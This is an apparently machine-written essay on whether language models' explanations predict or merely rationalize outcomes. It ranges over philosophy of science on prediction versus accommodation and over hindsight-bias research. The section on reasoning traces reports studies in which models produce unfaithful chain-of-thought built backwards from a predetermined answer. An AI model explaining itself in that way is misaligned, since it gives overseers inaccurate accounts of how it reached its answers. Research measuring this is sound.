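# Post-hoc rationalization and predictive explanation in the reasoning of language models

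## What separates an explanation that fits from one that predicts

People ask large language models to explain why a share price fell, why a government lost an election, or why the model itself picked one answer over another. The explanations usually read well, but that is weak evidence that they are good, because anyone who already knows the outcome can look for considerations that lead to it and leave out the ones that don't.

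A user tells a model that a central bank has left its interest rate unchanged and asks why. The model answers that growth is soft, earlier rate increases have not yet had their full effect, and the bank has time to wait. In a fresh conversation, the user tells the same model that the bank raised the rate. The model answers just as fluently that inflation is above target, energy costs are feeding into other prices, and delay would make inflation harder to control. Each explanation fits the decision the model was given, but both would be of little help to someone who wanted to know, the day before the meeting, what the bank would do.

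Real events in the last week of October 2026 were much like this imaginary example. The US Federal Reserve, the Bank of Japan, the European Central Bank and the Reserve Bank of New Zealand all held interest rates, while the Bank of Canada raised them. According to Morningstar's *Global Central Banks Hold Fire as They Face Down Inflation Threat* (2026), all of the banks noted the fallout from the same energy shock, which resulted from war in the Middle East. New Zealand's hold surprised forecasters, and its board had rejected a quarter-point rise by only 4 votes to 3, as Central Banking's *RBNZ delivers surprise hold in split decision* (2026) reported. If one member of the majority had switched sides, commentators would have had to explain a rise using the same energy prices and the same worries about growth.

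In *Your Strength as a Rationalist*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, concluded from cases like this that "if you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge." His point is that a hypothesis is useful for what it rules out. That verdict seems to me too strong for the model in the interest-rate example.

 

Fluent explanations of both outcomes show only that the model can explain either one. An experienced economist could also write both on request and still put the chance of a hold at 80%. A reader who sees one of the explanations can't tell from its fluency which outcome to have expected, or whether the model had any idea beforehand.

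### Rationalization and prediction

A *post-hoc rationalization* is an explanation that someone builds to lead to an outcome or answer that is already final. A *predictive explanation* is one that would have led someone who didn't know the outcome to consider it more likely than the alternatives.

An explanation makes an outcome more likely only if the conditions it cites have been more common before that outcome than before the alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives an interest-rate hold a 60% chance and a rise 40%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If an explanation cites conditions that have been three times as common before holds as before rises, the odds become 4.5 to 1, or about 82% for a hold. If the conditions have been equally common before both, the odds stay at 1.5 to 1. A hold is still more likely than a rise, but the explanation hasn't made it so, even if it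 is true. The energy shock of October 2026, taken alone, looks like that sort of explanation, since it doesn't distinguish Canada's rise from New Zealand's hold. A fuller account might distinguish them by including how much room each bank had to wait, which Morningstar noted varied widely.

Language models sometimes give the same explanation for opposite outcomes. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a model looks back at price moves in contracts on future events, where the price tracks the odds, and picks the news that best explains each move. One contract asked whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000 by the end of 2026. When its price dropped from 0.320 to 0.225, the model attributed most of the drop to an article reporting that Ethereum was trading flat. It often chose the same article for other Ethereum contracts,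 whichever way they had moved. The system did better on a contract about a Bank of Japan rate rise, where the chosen article appeared before the price went up and was about the rate rise itself. The paper treats the Ethereum case as an occasional failure, so the case is evidence that such explanations occur but gives little indication of how often.

The definitions do not divide explanations neatly into two piles. Rationalization is a matter of how an explanation came about, and prediction a matter of what it would have done for somebody who lacked the outcome. An engineer who explains a bridge collapse from the load and the strength of the steel writes afterwards, yet anyone could have done the same sums the day before. A rationalizer might even stumble on such an account. (Whether the order of theory and evidence matters in itself is an old dispute, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's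 *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces back to the nineteenth century.)

Checking that an explanation is true does not show that it predicts. Suppose worries about growth did decide the New Zealand central bank's vote to hold interest rates. A model told of the hold could correctly cite those worries, but it might have cited inflation just as readily if told of a rise. A forecaster who reasoned that a bank facing an energy shock would raise rates again after two increases made a specific prediction, which turned out to be wrong. An account that gives its favoured outcome an 80% probability should be wrong one time in five, so judging it requires many decisions.

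Plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation looks to a reader, does no better. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each of 200 answers to everyday questions. For example, the bedroom is a good place for someone without a car to listen to talk radio in private because it is a private space, and a poor one because many households share it. Neither argument adds any evidence. Still, on questions about social situations, people's ratings of wrong answers rose by 0.47 points on a five-point scale when they read the argument in favour, and fell by 0.49 when they read the argument against. Language models' ratings of the same answers moved in the same directions. However, arguments in favour of *correct* answers lowered people's ratings, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes it look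 doubtful. The study concerned common sense and not the outcomes of events, so it bears on the interest-rate example only by analogy.

### Explaining an event and explaining an answer

The people who voted caused the bank's hold. Suppose instead that the user asks the model before the meeting what the bank will do, gets the answer "hold", and then asks why it gave that answer. The user is now asking about the model's own output, which the model's computation caused.

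An explanation would have predicted the event if someone who had it before the meeting, with only the information available then, would have considered a hold more likely. The natural way to test an explanation of the model's answer is to ask the model related questions. If the model's explanation is that it answered "hold" because growth was soft, a reader should be able to predict its answer when the growth figures are strong. A version of a question with some details changed is a *counterfactual input*, and *simulatability* is how well an observer can predict the model's answers to related inputs after reading its explanation.

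*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) gives a clear example of this kind of failure. LLaMA-3.1-70B, now an old model, solved a problem about the weight of a box of sweets, and the researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. In its revision, the box starts at 3 pounds, triples to 9, gains 2 to reach 11 and then doubles to 22. When the researchers gave the model this revised problem, it answered 26. The model had got the arithmetic wrong and had also failed to predict its own answer.

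*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses language models as judges to predict another model's answer to a follow-up question. One problem is that a judge may simply repeat the model's original answer. The paper found that explanations generally reduced this copying, which suggests that the judges were using them, but less copying doesn't necessarily mean more accurate predictions.

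An explanation can describe the model's reasoning accurately and the human decision badly, or the reverse. A model may correctly report that it based its forecast on growth figures when the board voted for other reasons. It may also recite the board's actual reasons from published minutes when its own answer came from remembering a headline. Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that an account faithful to a model's computation may not identify what produced a person's choice. Wang also describes a system that predicts correctly and then attaches a persuasive story. Its forecasts and explanations would both look good, even though the explanations contributed nothing. One remedy Wang proposes is to withhold or swap the outcome and see whether the explanation holds up, as the user does in the interest-rate example.

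### Training, cutoffs and reasoning traces

A language model might learn an outcome through its training. Developers collect a very large body of text and split it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next one. After "the central bank left its interest rate", for example, it might give "unchanged" a high probability and "banana" almost none. A training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable in that context. After a vast number of such adjustments, the model can continue text on most subjects. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions.

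This procedure does not separate what people wrote before an event from what they wrote after it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that the model also absorbs accounts written in retrospect, and can learn an event together with its outcome.

A model's *training cutoff* is the date of the latest text in its training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. That model has no information about the October rate decisions unless a search tool or a user supplies it, but its training data may well include both the news and the commentary on a decision from 2024. A single cutoff date is also imprecise, since Anthropic's *models overview* lists one model with training data up to January 2026 but reliable knowledge only up to August 2025.

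Many models write out intermediate steps, called the *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before or with the answer. These steps can change the answer that follows them, because each new token depends on the tokens before it. But the model's internal state may already favour "hold" before the first step appears, in which case the trace leads up to an answer it did not determine.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation of an answer reflects what produced the answer. It differs from plausibility and from the correctness of the answer. As Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable*, a model can give a wrong answer along with a faithful account of how it got there. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two expert annotators labelled 1,183 reasoning traces from four models on questions in logic, mathematics, biology and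 general fact. They judged 185 of the 790 traces that ended in a correct answer unfaithful (23%), and 189 of the 393 that ended in a wrong answer faithful (48%). Faithful traces were therefore more common with correct answers, but a correct answer did not guarantee one. The annotators attributed about 42% of the unfaithful traces to reasoning built backwards from a predetermined answer, and nearly all the rest to steps with no real connection to the question or the answer. However, they could not look inside the models and relied on visible signs such as skipped steps, so their labels are informed guesses.

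### Scoring a forecast

If predictive explanations are supposed to shift probabilities, we need a way to score those probabilities. The usual one is the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability of a hold | Score if the bank holds | Score if it does not |
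|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards honest forecasts. If the real chance of the event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), and can lower it only by bringing *p* closer to *q*. The second term depends only on *q*. For a coin flip it equals 0.25, so no explanation could produce a better average score. The 4–3 vote is a reason not to expect much from anyone's forecast of New Zealand's decision, though it does not prove that the decision was a coin flip.

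The score measures only the forecast probability, not the reasons given for it, so judging an explanation requires comparing forecasts made with and without it. If an explanation moves a reader from 60% to 82% confidence that the bank will hold rates, the reader's score improves from 0.16 to about 0.03 if the bank holds, but worsens from 0.36 to about 0.67 if it raises them. A single case is weak evidence either way, so researchers average over many.

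### Three questions for the evidence

The interest-rate example runs together three questions that need different evidence.

1. *Do models produce predictive explanations?* For events, this calls for forecasts by a model that lacks the outcome, and a check on whether its explanations improve them. For the model's own answers, it calls for tests on related questions.
2. *Do models rationalize?* Here the experimenter changes the outcome or the answer, keeps everything else the same, and watches whether the explanation changes to suit.
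3. *Can models recognize which they have done?* This needs cases where the experimenter already knows, for instance because the experimenter supplied the outcome, and can compare that knowledge with the model's own report.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. A model could forecast rate decisions well in September and then, when told of a surprise in October, explain it as though it had been obvious. Small models can both rationalize and predict badly in the same answer. In *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B had to draw a graph of how news events would move various assets and justify each link. For one event, it wrote that the dollar would strengthen as investors sought safety, but marked the link as a fall in the dollar. Someone who read only the justification would have assumed it explained the forecast, but it supported the opposite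 forecast.

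## Prediction versus accommodation in the testing of theories

Experiments that hide an outcome from the explainer, or swap it for another, are worth running only if an explanation made without the outcome deserves more trust than one made with it. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether it does, mostly with physics and chemistry in mind. They say a theory *accommodates* evidence that was used to build it, and *predicts* evidence that it fits without having been built to fit.

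*Predictivism* is the view that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory was built to fit it. In its strong form, prediction itself adds support, so this difference should matter even to a judge who knew everything else about the theory and the evidence. In its weak form, prediction is only a sign of something else that adds support, such as a reliable method, so a judge who could see the method directly could ignore whether the theory predicted the evidence.

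Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, illustrate the intuition behind both forms with three imaginary scientists. The first derives a prediction from her theory, tests it and turns out to be right. The second collects some evidence and then alters her theory to fit it. The third does the same in secret, then publicly "predicts" what she has already seen. Most people feel that the third scientist has cheated, and that she has done more than lie about when she collected her evidence. But if prediction and accommodation supported a theory equally well, her lie would not affect how well the evidence supports hers.

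### Novelty in time and novelty in use

Karl Popper, the best-known defender of prediction, counted evidence as novel only if nobody knew it when the theorist built the theory. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts slightly from orbit to orbit, and astronomers knew this long before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it. By Popper's rule, then, relativity did not predict the shift. But if Einstein did not use the measurement to build the theory, it is hard to see why the theory should get less credit because the shift was already known. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, takes the case to show that dates are the wrong criterion. Most recent writers agree, and ask instead whether the evidence is *use-novel*, meaning that the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, even if it was already known.

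The change has a drawback, because what a theorist had in mind is harder to check than a date. A theorist who knew of a result may have shaped the theory to fit it without noticing. One response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Michael Gardner, is to count evidence as novel only if the theorist did not know of it. Jarrett Leplin objected to the whole approach, arguing that a theorist's hopes and intentions have nothing to do with whether the theory is any good. John Worrall tried to avoid this objection by asking whether anyone *needed* the evidence to arrive at the theory. That question is about the theory's logic, and people can answer it without knowing what the theorist was thinking, at least when the theory is precise enough.

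### The case that the order makes no difference

The argument against predictivism is that how far evidence supports a theory depends on what the theory says and what the evidence is. Neither changes with when someone wrote down the theory or made the observation. So once both are known, learning which came first should not affect anyone's confidence in the theory.

John Stuart Mill held this view in the 1840s, and John Maynard Keynes, in 1921, called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keynes also explained why so many people believe in it. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for proposing it, while someone who constructs one to match the data may have no reason except the match. The earlier hypothesis is better supported because of that other reason, so a lucky guess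 made just as early would lack the extra support.

An example from Colin Howson refutes the extreme view, sometimes called the *null support thesis*, that evidence never supports a theory built to fit it. An urn holds black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Someone draws 1,000 tickets, replacing each one, and finds 300 black. The hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets are black comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well.

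Ronald Giere defended the extreme view that evidence used to construct a theory cannot support it, arguing that such evidence had no chance of refuting the theory. Deborah Mayo pointed out that "no chance of refuting" is ambiguous. A teacher who averages a class's test scores will get an average that fits the scores *whatever the scores are*. This does not mean the average would fit them *whether or not it was the true average*, because a false average would not fit.

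Bayesians face a related puzzle, the *problem of old evidence*. On their standard definition, evidence *e* supports a hypothesis *h* if P(*h* | *e*) is greater than P(*h*). Once everyone is certain of *e*, however, P(*e*) is 1 and the two quantities are equal, so no known fact could support any hypothesis. Mercury's orbit, for example, could not have supported Einstein's theory of general relativity. Howson's remedy was to use the probabilities a person would have had without knowing *e*. A predictive explanation is defined in the same way, but this is hard to apply because people who know an outcome tend to overrate how foreseeable it was (hindsight bias).

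### Coin tosses and reliable methods

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, accepts that a theory and the evidence *E* together fix the probability of the theory given *E*. But *E* need not be all the evidence we have. We may also know whether the theorist had seen *E* before proposing the theory, and the argument does not show that this fact is irrelevant.

To show how predicting in advance could be relevant, Maher imagines a subject who watches 99 tosses of an ordinary coin, reads back the results, and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. Another subject predicts all 100 tosses in advance, also ending with heads, and the first 99 predictions are correct. Both have asserted the same sequence, and the same 99 results match it. Yet the people Maher asked put the chance of heads on the last toss at about 1/2 for the subject who watched and close to 1 for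 the one who predicted.

Some arithmetic makes the reaction look reasonable. Suppose, as Maher does for simplicity, that a subject's method is either perfect or no better than guessing, and that an onlooker initially gives it a one-in-a-million chance of being perfect. A guesser gets 20 tosses right about once in 1,048,576 attempts. After 20 correct calls, foresight and luck are about equally probable, and after 30 the odds favour foresight by more than 1,000 to 1. If the subject instead reads back results he has already seen, the onlooker's estimate stays at one in a million, because he could do that whether or not his method worked.

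On this view, called weak predictivism, successful prediction is evidence of a reliable method, and the method's reliability makes the rest of the theory credible. The effect therefore disappears if the onlooker is already certain that the method is perfect or that it is guesswork. It can even reverse. Maher describes an experimenter who secretly tosses the coin beforehand and lets subjects see the first 99 results only when the last toss was heads. An onlooker who knew this should bet on heads when the subject has seen the results.

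Maher's historical example is Dmitri Mendeleev, whose 1871 periodic table contained 62 elements and had gaps that he said undiscovered elements would fill. After chemists found two of the missing elements, gallium and scandium, their confidence in his third prediction rose sharply, which is odd if the discoveries had only increased the number of supporting cases from 62 to 64. However, Douglas and Magnus note that historians still dispute how much chemists accepted the table because of the new elements and how much because of its neat arrangement of the known ones. Some of Mendeleev's other predictions were wrong.

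Marc Lange thinks the coin example is misleading. In his version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the first 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails, and both subjects say that the alternation will continue. We then trust the two subjects about equally. Lange concludes that the intuition doesn't depend on prediction as such. In the original example, the 99 results looked like an *arbitrary conjunction*, a list of claims in which the truth of one gives no reason to believe the next. Predicting them all correctly suggests that something we haven't noticed connects them. When the pattern is already obvious, we don't need successful predictions as evidence that it exists.

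Lange's example counts heavily against strong predictivism but not against weak predictivism, and his own view is a version of the weak form. He and Maher disagree about what prediction is a sign of. Worrall rejects both diagnoses in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013). He argues that Maher never identifies a scientifically significant way in which time order matters, and that the examples depend on whether the evidence was needed to fill in a part of the theory that the theory left open, rather than on arbitrary conjunction.

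### What a flexible theory gains from fitting

A numerical example illustrates Worrall's idea. Suppose that two theories of a central bank's behaviour start at even odds. The first gives a hold in interest rates a probability of 0.9, and the second gives it 0.5. If the bank holds, the *likelihood ratio* is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The odds become 1.8 to 1, and the first theory's probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.64. If the bank raises rates, the ratio is 0.1/0.5, and the first theory's probability falls to about 0.17, a larger change than the rise after a hold.

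Suppose a commentator prepares two explanations before a central bank's interest rate decision: weak growth if the bank holds rates, and inflation if it raises them. He is certain to have an explanation that fits either outcome, whether or not he understands the bank. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/1, and his having a fitting explanation isn't evidence either way about his understanding.

Mill could fairly object that the weak-growth story, taken on its own, also gives a probability of 0.9 to a hold, so if only a theory's content matters, the story's probability should also rise to 0.64.

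The commentator's explanation started with a lower probability. Before the meeting, the commentator held only a general framework, on which the bank responds to either growth or inflation, without specifying which. Suppose the framework has a probability of 0.5, split equally between a growth version, on which a hold has probability 0.9, and an inflation version, on which it has probability 0.1. Overall, the framework gives a hold a probability of (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, the same as the rival does.

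| | Before the decision | After a hold |
|---|---|---|
| Growth version | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Inflation version | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| The framework as a whole | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The rival theory | 0.50 | 0.50 |

So Mill is right that the outcome supports the growth version, whose probability nearly doubles. That increase comes entirely from the inflation version, so the framework's probability doesn't change. Howson used much the same reasoning against predictivism, since the result depends on the lower starting probability and the calculation doesn't include any dates.

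Worrall's example comes from optics. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp, but a physicist can calculate it by passing the light through two slits and measuring the bands of light and dark. The bands support that wavelength if the wave theory is true, but they give no reason to believe the theory. Once the wavelength is fixed, the theory predicts what the same light will do in a different experiment, and a correct prediction there supports the theory itself.

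Douglas and Magnus find this too stark, because it lets accommodated evidence count for nothing in favour of the general theory. The arithmetic supports their objection, since the framework in the table gains nothing only because its probability was evenly split between its versions. If the commentator had given the growth version 80% of that probability before the meeting, the chance of a hold under the framework would have been 0.74, and the hold would have raised the framework's probability from 0.5 to about 0.60. A theory can leave an outcome open and still favour it over others, in which case that outcome gives the theory some support.

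### Overfitting

Using data to fill in a theory becomes riskier as the theory gains adjustable parts. Measurements contain random error, and a theory with enough adjustable parts will fit the error along with the pattern, which is called *overfitting*. In *When a good fit can be bad*, Pitt and Myung warn psychologists who build models of the mind that a model can fit well because of properties unrelated to how close it is to the truth.

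Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a poor method only when the people using it fail to guard against overfitting. One safeguard is the *Akaike Information Criterion*, which estimates how well a model will predict new data. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the model's best-fitting version gives to the existing data, and subtracts *k*, the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose that ten noisy measurements lie roughly along a line. The best straight line has two parameters and a log probability of, say, −13, so it scores −15. A curve with ten parameters can pass through every point and have a log probability of −9, but it scores −19. The line will therefore probably predict new data better, even though it fits the existing data less closely.

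The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two scientists whom Hitchcock and Sober use to illustrate the problem. Penny builds her theory from part of a data set and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If they arrive at the same theory, we have no reason to trust Penny's more. If their theories differ but we can calculate both scores, we can choose between them using the scores alone. Penny's success gives us a reason to prefer her theory only when we cannot see the theories or do not know how the scientists built them. It counts in her favor then because someone who had overfitted the early data would probably have got the later data wrong.

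This makes prediction a substitute for an inspection we could in principle carry out. Douglas and Magnus reply that the inspection depends on judgements that the formula cannot supply. One can turn the ten-parameter curve into a new model with one parameter by treating the fitted values of the other nine as though they had been constants all along. The new model fits as well as the old one, but its score is now −10, comfortably better than the line's. According to *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, this trick breaks the general rule that trading fit against simplicity works only among models one had a reason to consider independently of the current data. Using the formula therefore requires knowing the history that it was supposed to make unnecessary.

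Theories that are not curves may have no parameters to count. When chemists found that some substances gain weight when burned, supporters of phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, proposed that it had negative weight. This patch is easy to see now, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Lipton argued that the person applying a patch is often badly placed to see it and may sincerely judge the repaired theory to be as coherent as the original. A theorist who predicted the evidence did not need to patch the theory to fit it.

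### Choosing among many explanations

A simple explanation with no adjustable parts can still fit an outcome only because someone picked it from a long list after seeing that outcome. Mayo gives the example of a study that compared a large number of infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting and adjustment to school, and found several high correlations. With so many pairs to compare, some high correlations were likely to appear by chance, and a researcher who reported only those would have been reporting a result of the number of comparisons made.

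This effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose a commentator has 20 independent stories, all wrong, and each has a 0.2 chance of fitting the outcome by luck. The chance that none fits is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01, so at least one fits with probability about 0.99. On average, he will have four to choose from. If he had named one of these stories beforehand, it would have fitted with probability 0.2.

If a correct story would fit with probability 0.9 and an incorrect one with probability 0.2, the fit of a story named beforehand has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which is respectable evidence. Somebody who hears only that the commentator found a fitting story among his 20 learns almost nothing about whether one of them is correct. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.01, because the search would nearly always succeed even if all 20 were wrong.

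Real stories overlap, which lowers the chance of a lucky fit. If the 20 are variations on five ideas, and all the variations on an idea stand or fall together, the chance drops to about 0.67. It drops much further, to about 0.15, if each of the 20 stories has to fit three separate outcomes, with a 0.2 chance each time. Searching through many explanations is therefore not disqualifying by itself, provided that the searcher reports how many there were and the evidence is demanding enough to eliminate most of them.

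Selection can also weaken the evidence that a successful prediction provides. Douglas and Magnus recount an objection to the coin-toss example from Eric Barnes, who imagines a community of people trying to predict tosses. If the community is large enough, someone will succeed by luck, like a lottery winner. If a million people each call 20 tosses, the chance that at least one of them gets every toss right is about 0.61. The objection has little practical force for 99 tosses, since it would take around 6 × 10²⁹ guessers to make a lucky success similarly likely. Recording a forecast early prevents the outcome from influencing it, but does not stop an audience from looking only at the forecasters who turned out to be right.

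### An advantage for accommodation

On the views discussed so far, accommodation is at best no worse than prediction. Dellsén argues that it also has an advantage. Scientists who have already announced a prediction have a motive to make the data agree with it, while those who have not yet formed the hypothesis cannot bias the data towards it. Other things being equal, then, we should be more confident that accommodated data are accurate, and therefore more confident in the hypothesis they support.

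The bending need not be deliberate. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by a slight brightening of electric sparks. More than 40 French scientists reported the same effect, but N-rays do not exist. Gregor Mendel expected yellow and green peas in a ratio of 3 to 1, based on his laws of inheritance, and he reported 3.01 to 1. The statistician R. A. Fisher later concluded that somebody, perhaps an assistant, had falsified data from most of Mendel's experiments to match what Mendel expected. Dellsén also cites an analysis of surveys in which 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had.

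The formal version uses a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for cases in which the evidence *D* is itself uncertain. The new probability of the hypothesis *H* is

P(*H* | *D*) × P(*D*) + P(*H* | not *D*) × P(not *D*),

where P(*D*) is our present confidence that the data are accurate. Suppose that *H* has a probability of 0.8 if the data are accurate and 0.4 if they are not. A reader who is 98% sure of accommodated data should give *H* about 0.79, and a reader who is only 90% sure of predicted data should give it 0.76. With these invented figures the advantage is real but small, and it shrinks further as fraud becomes less likely.

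The advantage of accommodation also depends on who controls the data. Dellsén grants that it more or less vanishes for someone who collected the data personally, and may vanish when other people can easily check them. A central bank's decision, for example, is a matter of public record, so no commentator can falsify it. Dellsén also notes that an accommodating scientist has no need to tamper with the data because he can alter the hypothesis instead. That freedom makes the data more trustworthy but the fit less impressive. Dellsén does not claim that accommodation is better overall. His view is compatible with weak predictivism, and he thinks that in most cases prediction and accommodation each have an advantage, with no obvious way to tell which is larger.

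### What to ask about an explanation

Robin Collins, a critic of predictivism, says the real issue is whether learning of a successful prediction should raise our confidence in a theory when we already know all its relevant features. He says it should not, which is persuasive when the question is put that way. Roger White is one of the few who still disagree, arguing that even well-informed scientists cannot fully see how reliable their instruments and standards of judgement are. But this reliability seems to be another hidden feature that successful prediction indicates, so White seems to be defending the weak form of predictivism while calling it the strong form.

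Douglas and Magnus object to the question because no researcher has that kind of complete view. They hold that prediction usefully indicates several things at once, including freedom from overfitting, a theory's relevance to new phenomena, and the soundness of a scientist's background assumptions, many of which nobody has written down. No single formula covers them all. This seems right as a description of practice, and it concedes the critics' main point that prediction is valuable for what it indicates.

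How much the history matters also depends on how secure the general framework is. Nobody minds that the estimate of the proportion of black tickets came from the draws, because nobody doubts that the urn contains some fixed proportion of them. The framework is less secure in economics. *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics* argues that the need for prediction there is closely connected to the role of orthodox economic theory, and that people who are not committed to that theory should often demand correct forecasts, not just success with past data. Someone who explains an interest-rate decision is usually asking the audience to accept both the framework and the particular explanation.

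Where the framework is in doubt, the important questions are whether the outcome influenced the choice of explanation and how many other outcomes the explanation could have fit. The date of an explanation is only a rough guide to either. Suppose an analyst explains the bank's decision last week to hold rates with a formula that a colleague published years ago, using numbers fixed from earlier decisions. The analyst knows the outcome, but it did not influence the formula's content, nor his choice of formula unless he tried many others first. The formula would also have been wrong if the bank had raised rates. Another analyst writes, the day before the meeting, that the bank will weigh the risks to growth against the risks to inflation. That forecast was made before the decision, but it was compatible with anything the bank might have decided.

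## Hindsight bias in people and in models told the outcome

Most people who explain an event have no formula fixed in advance, so they look back at what anyone knew beforehand and judge how strongly it pointed to what happened. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome distorts that judgement.

### Fischhoff's experiments

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which few of them would have heard of. According to *Hindsight bias*, an online essay about this research, four groups each learned of a different ending, presented as the historical one, and a fifth group learned of none. All the students then estimated the probability of each of the four endings.

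| Ending | Probability from students told no ending | Probability from students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each group thought the ending it was told had been 15 to 23 points more likely than the uninformed students did. They had all read the same account, and at least three of the four groups were told a false ending. Each group had only about 20 students, but Fischhoff found the same pattern with other stories, for both likely and unlikely endings.

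The students also rated how relevant each fact in the account was, and these ratings changed with the ending they had heard. The relevance ratings matter more for explanations than the probabilities do, because a student who believes that the Gurkhas won will consider different facts important than one who believes that they lost, and will probably feel that this choice follows from the facts alone.

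Fischhoff ran two further experiments to test whether the students were just using everything they knew, including the ending. In one, students who knew the ending had to answer as they would have without knowing it. In the other, they had to estimate the answers of students who didn't know it. Both times they gave the known ending too high a probability. They were largely unaware that the ending had affected them, so they had no reason to correct for it. Fischhoff named the effect "creeping determinism", which AHRQ's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005) explains as a tendency to see reported outcomes as having been relatively inevitable. In 2021, Jieying Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on people's own answers with 890 participants and found the same bias, at about 0.6 standard deviations on average.

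Psychologists now divide hindsight bias into three components. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that a central bank will hold interest rates, and it does. If they later remember having said 60%, they have a *distorted memory*. If they decide that the economy left the bank no choice, they are exaggerating the decision's *inevitability*. If they decide that any competent observer would have seen it coming, they are exaggerating its *foreseeability*. Each can occur without the others. For example, a person can believe that the strain on a fault made an earthquake inevitable and also that nobody could have foreseen it.

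Ruth Beyth and Fischhoff tested memory by asking students to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. Most students overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A language model in a fresh conversation has no earlier forecast to recall, so experiments on models mostly concern judgments of how inevitable or foreseeable an outcome was.

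### Floods, juries and reasonable updating

Foreseeability matters in law because courts ask what a defendant should have known. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski told participants about a city deciding whether to pay someone to watch a drawbridge that might block the river and cause a flood. The city had a duty to take this precaution if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Of the participants who saw only what the city knew at the time, 76% thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution. A second group also learned that a flood had happened, and 57% of them found the city negligent. A third group learned about the flood and was explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% of them found the city negligent.

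Bernstein and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, see hindsight bias in a real trial. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former government official to six years in prison over an earthquake that had killed about 300 people in L'Aquila. The trial is less clear evidence of the bias than the experiment, because the judge blamed the group for careless and falsely reassuring statements rather than for failing to predict the earthquake. An appeal court later acquitted the scientists.

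Changing one's mind after learning an outcome is not always a bias. Suppose a juror thinks the chance of a flood was probably 5%, but allows a one-in-five chance that it was 20%. A flood is four times as likely at 20% as at 5%, so after learning that one happened, the juror should consider the two figures equally likely. The juror's confidence that the risk was above 10% has then risen from 20% to 50% through sound reasoning. In the experiment, support for the view that the city should have acted rose from 24% to 57%, a similar change.

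The juror, though, has learned how dangerous the bridge actually was, while negligence depends on how dangerous it looked to the city before the flood. The flood is good evidence of the actual danger but close to irrelevant to negligence, and the participants may well have answered the easier question of how dangerous the bridge was.

Learning an outcome can reasonably change someone's estimate of what she would have predicted beforehand. Suppose a reader thinks she was equally likely to have given an event a 30% or a 70% chance, so her best guess is 50%. If her forecasts would have been well calibrated, the event's occurrence is evidence that she would have said 70%, and her best guess should rise to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. In general, under the same assumption, the guess should rise by the variance of the possible forecasts divided by their mean.

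This formula gives a rough idea of how much of Fischhoff's result could arise without bias. A rise from 33.8% to 57.2% needs a variance of about 0.079, or a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Students with the account in front of them would have to be almost completely unsure how they would have judged it without knowing the outcome. A few students may have been that unsure, but it is hard to believe that the average student was, and it does not fit with their being unaware of any influence from the outcome.

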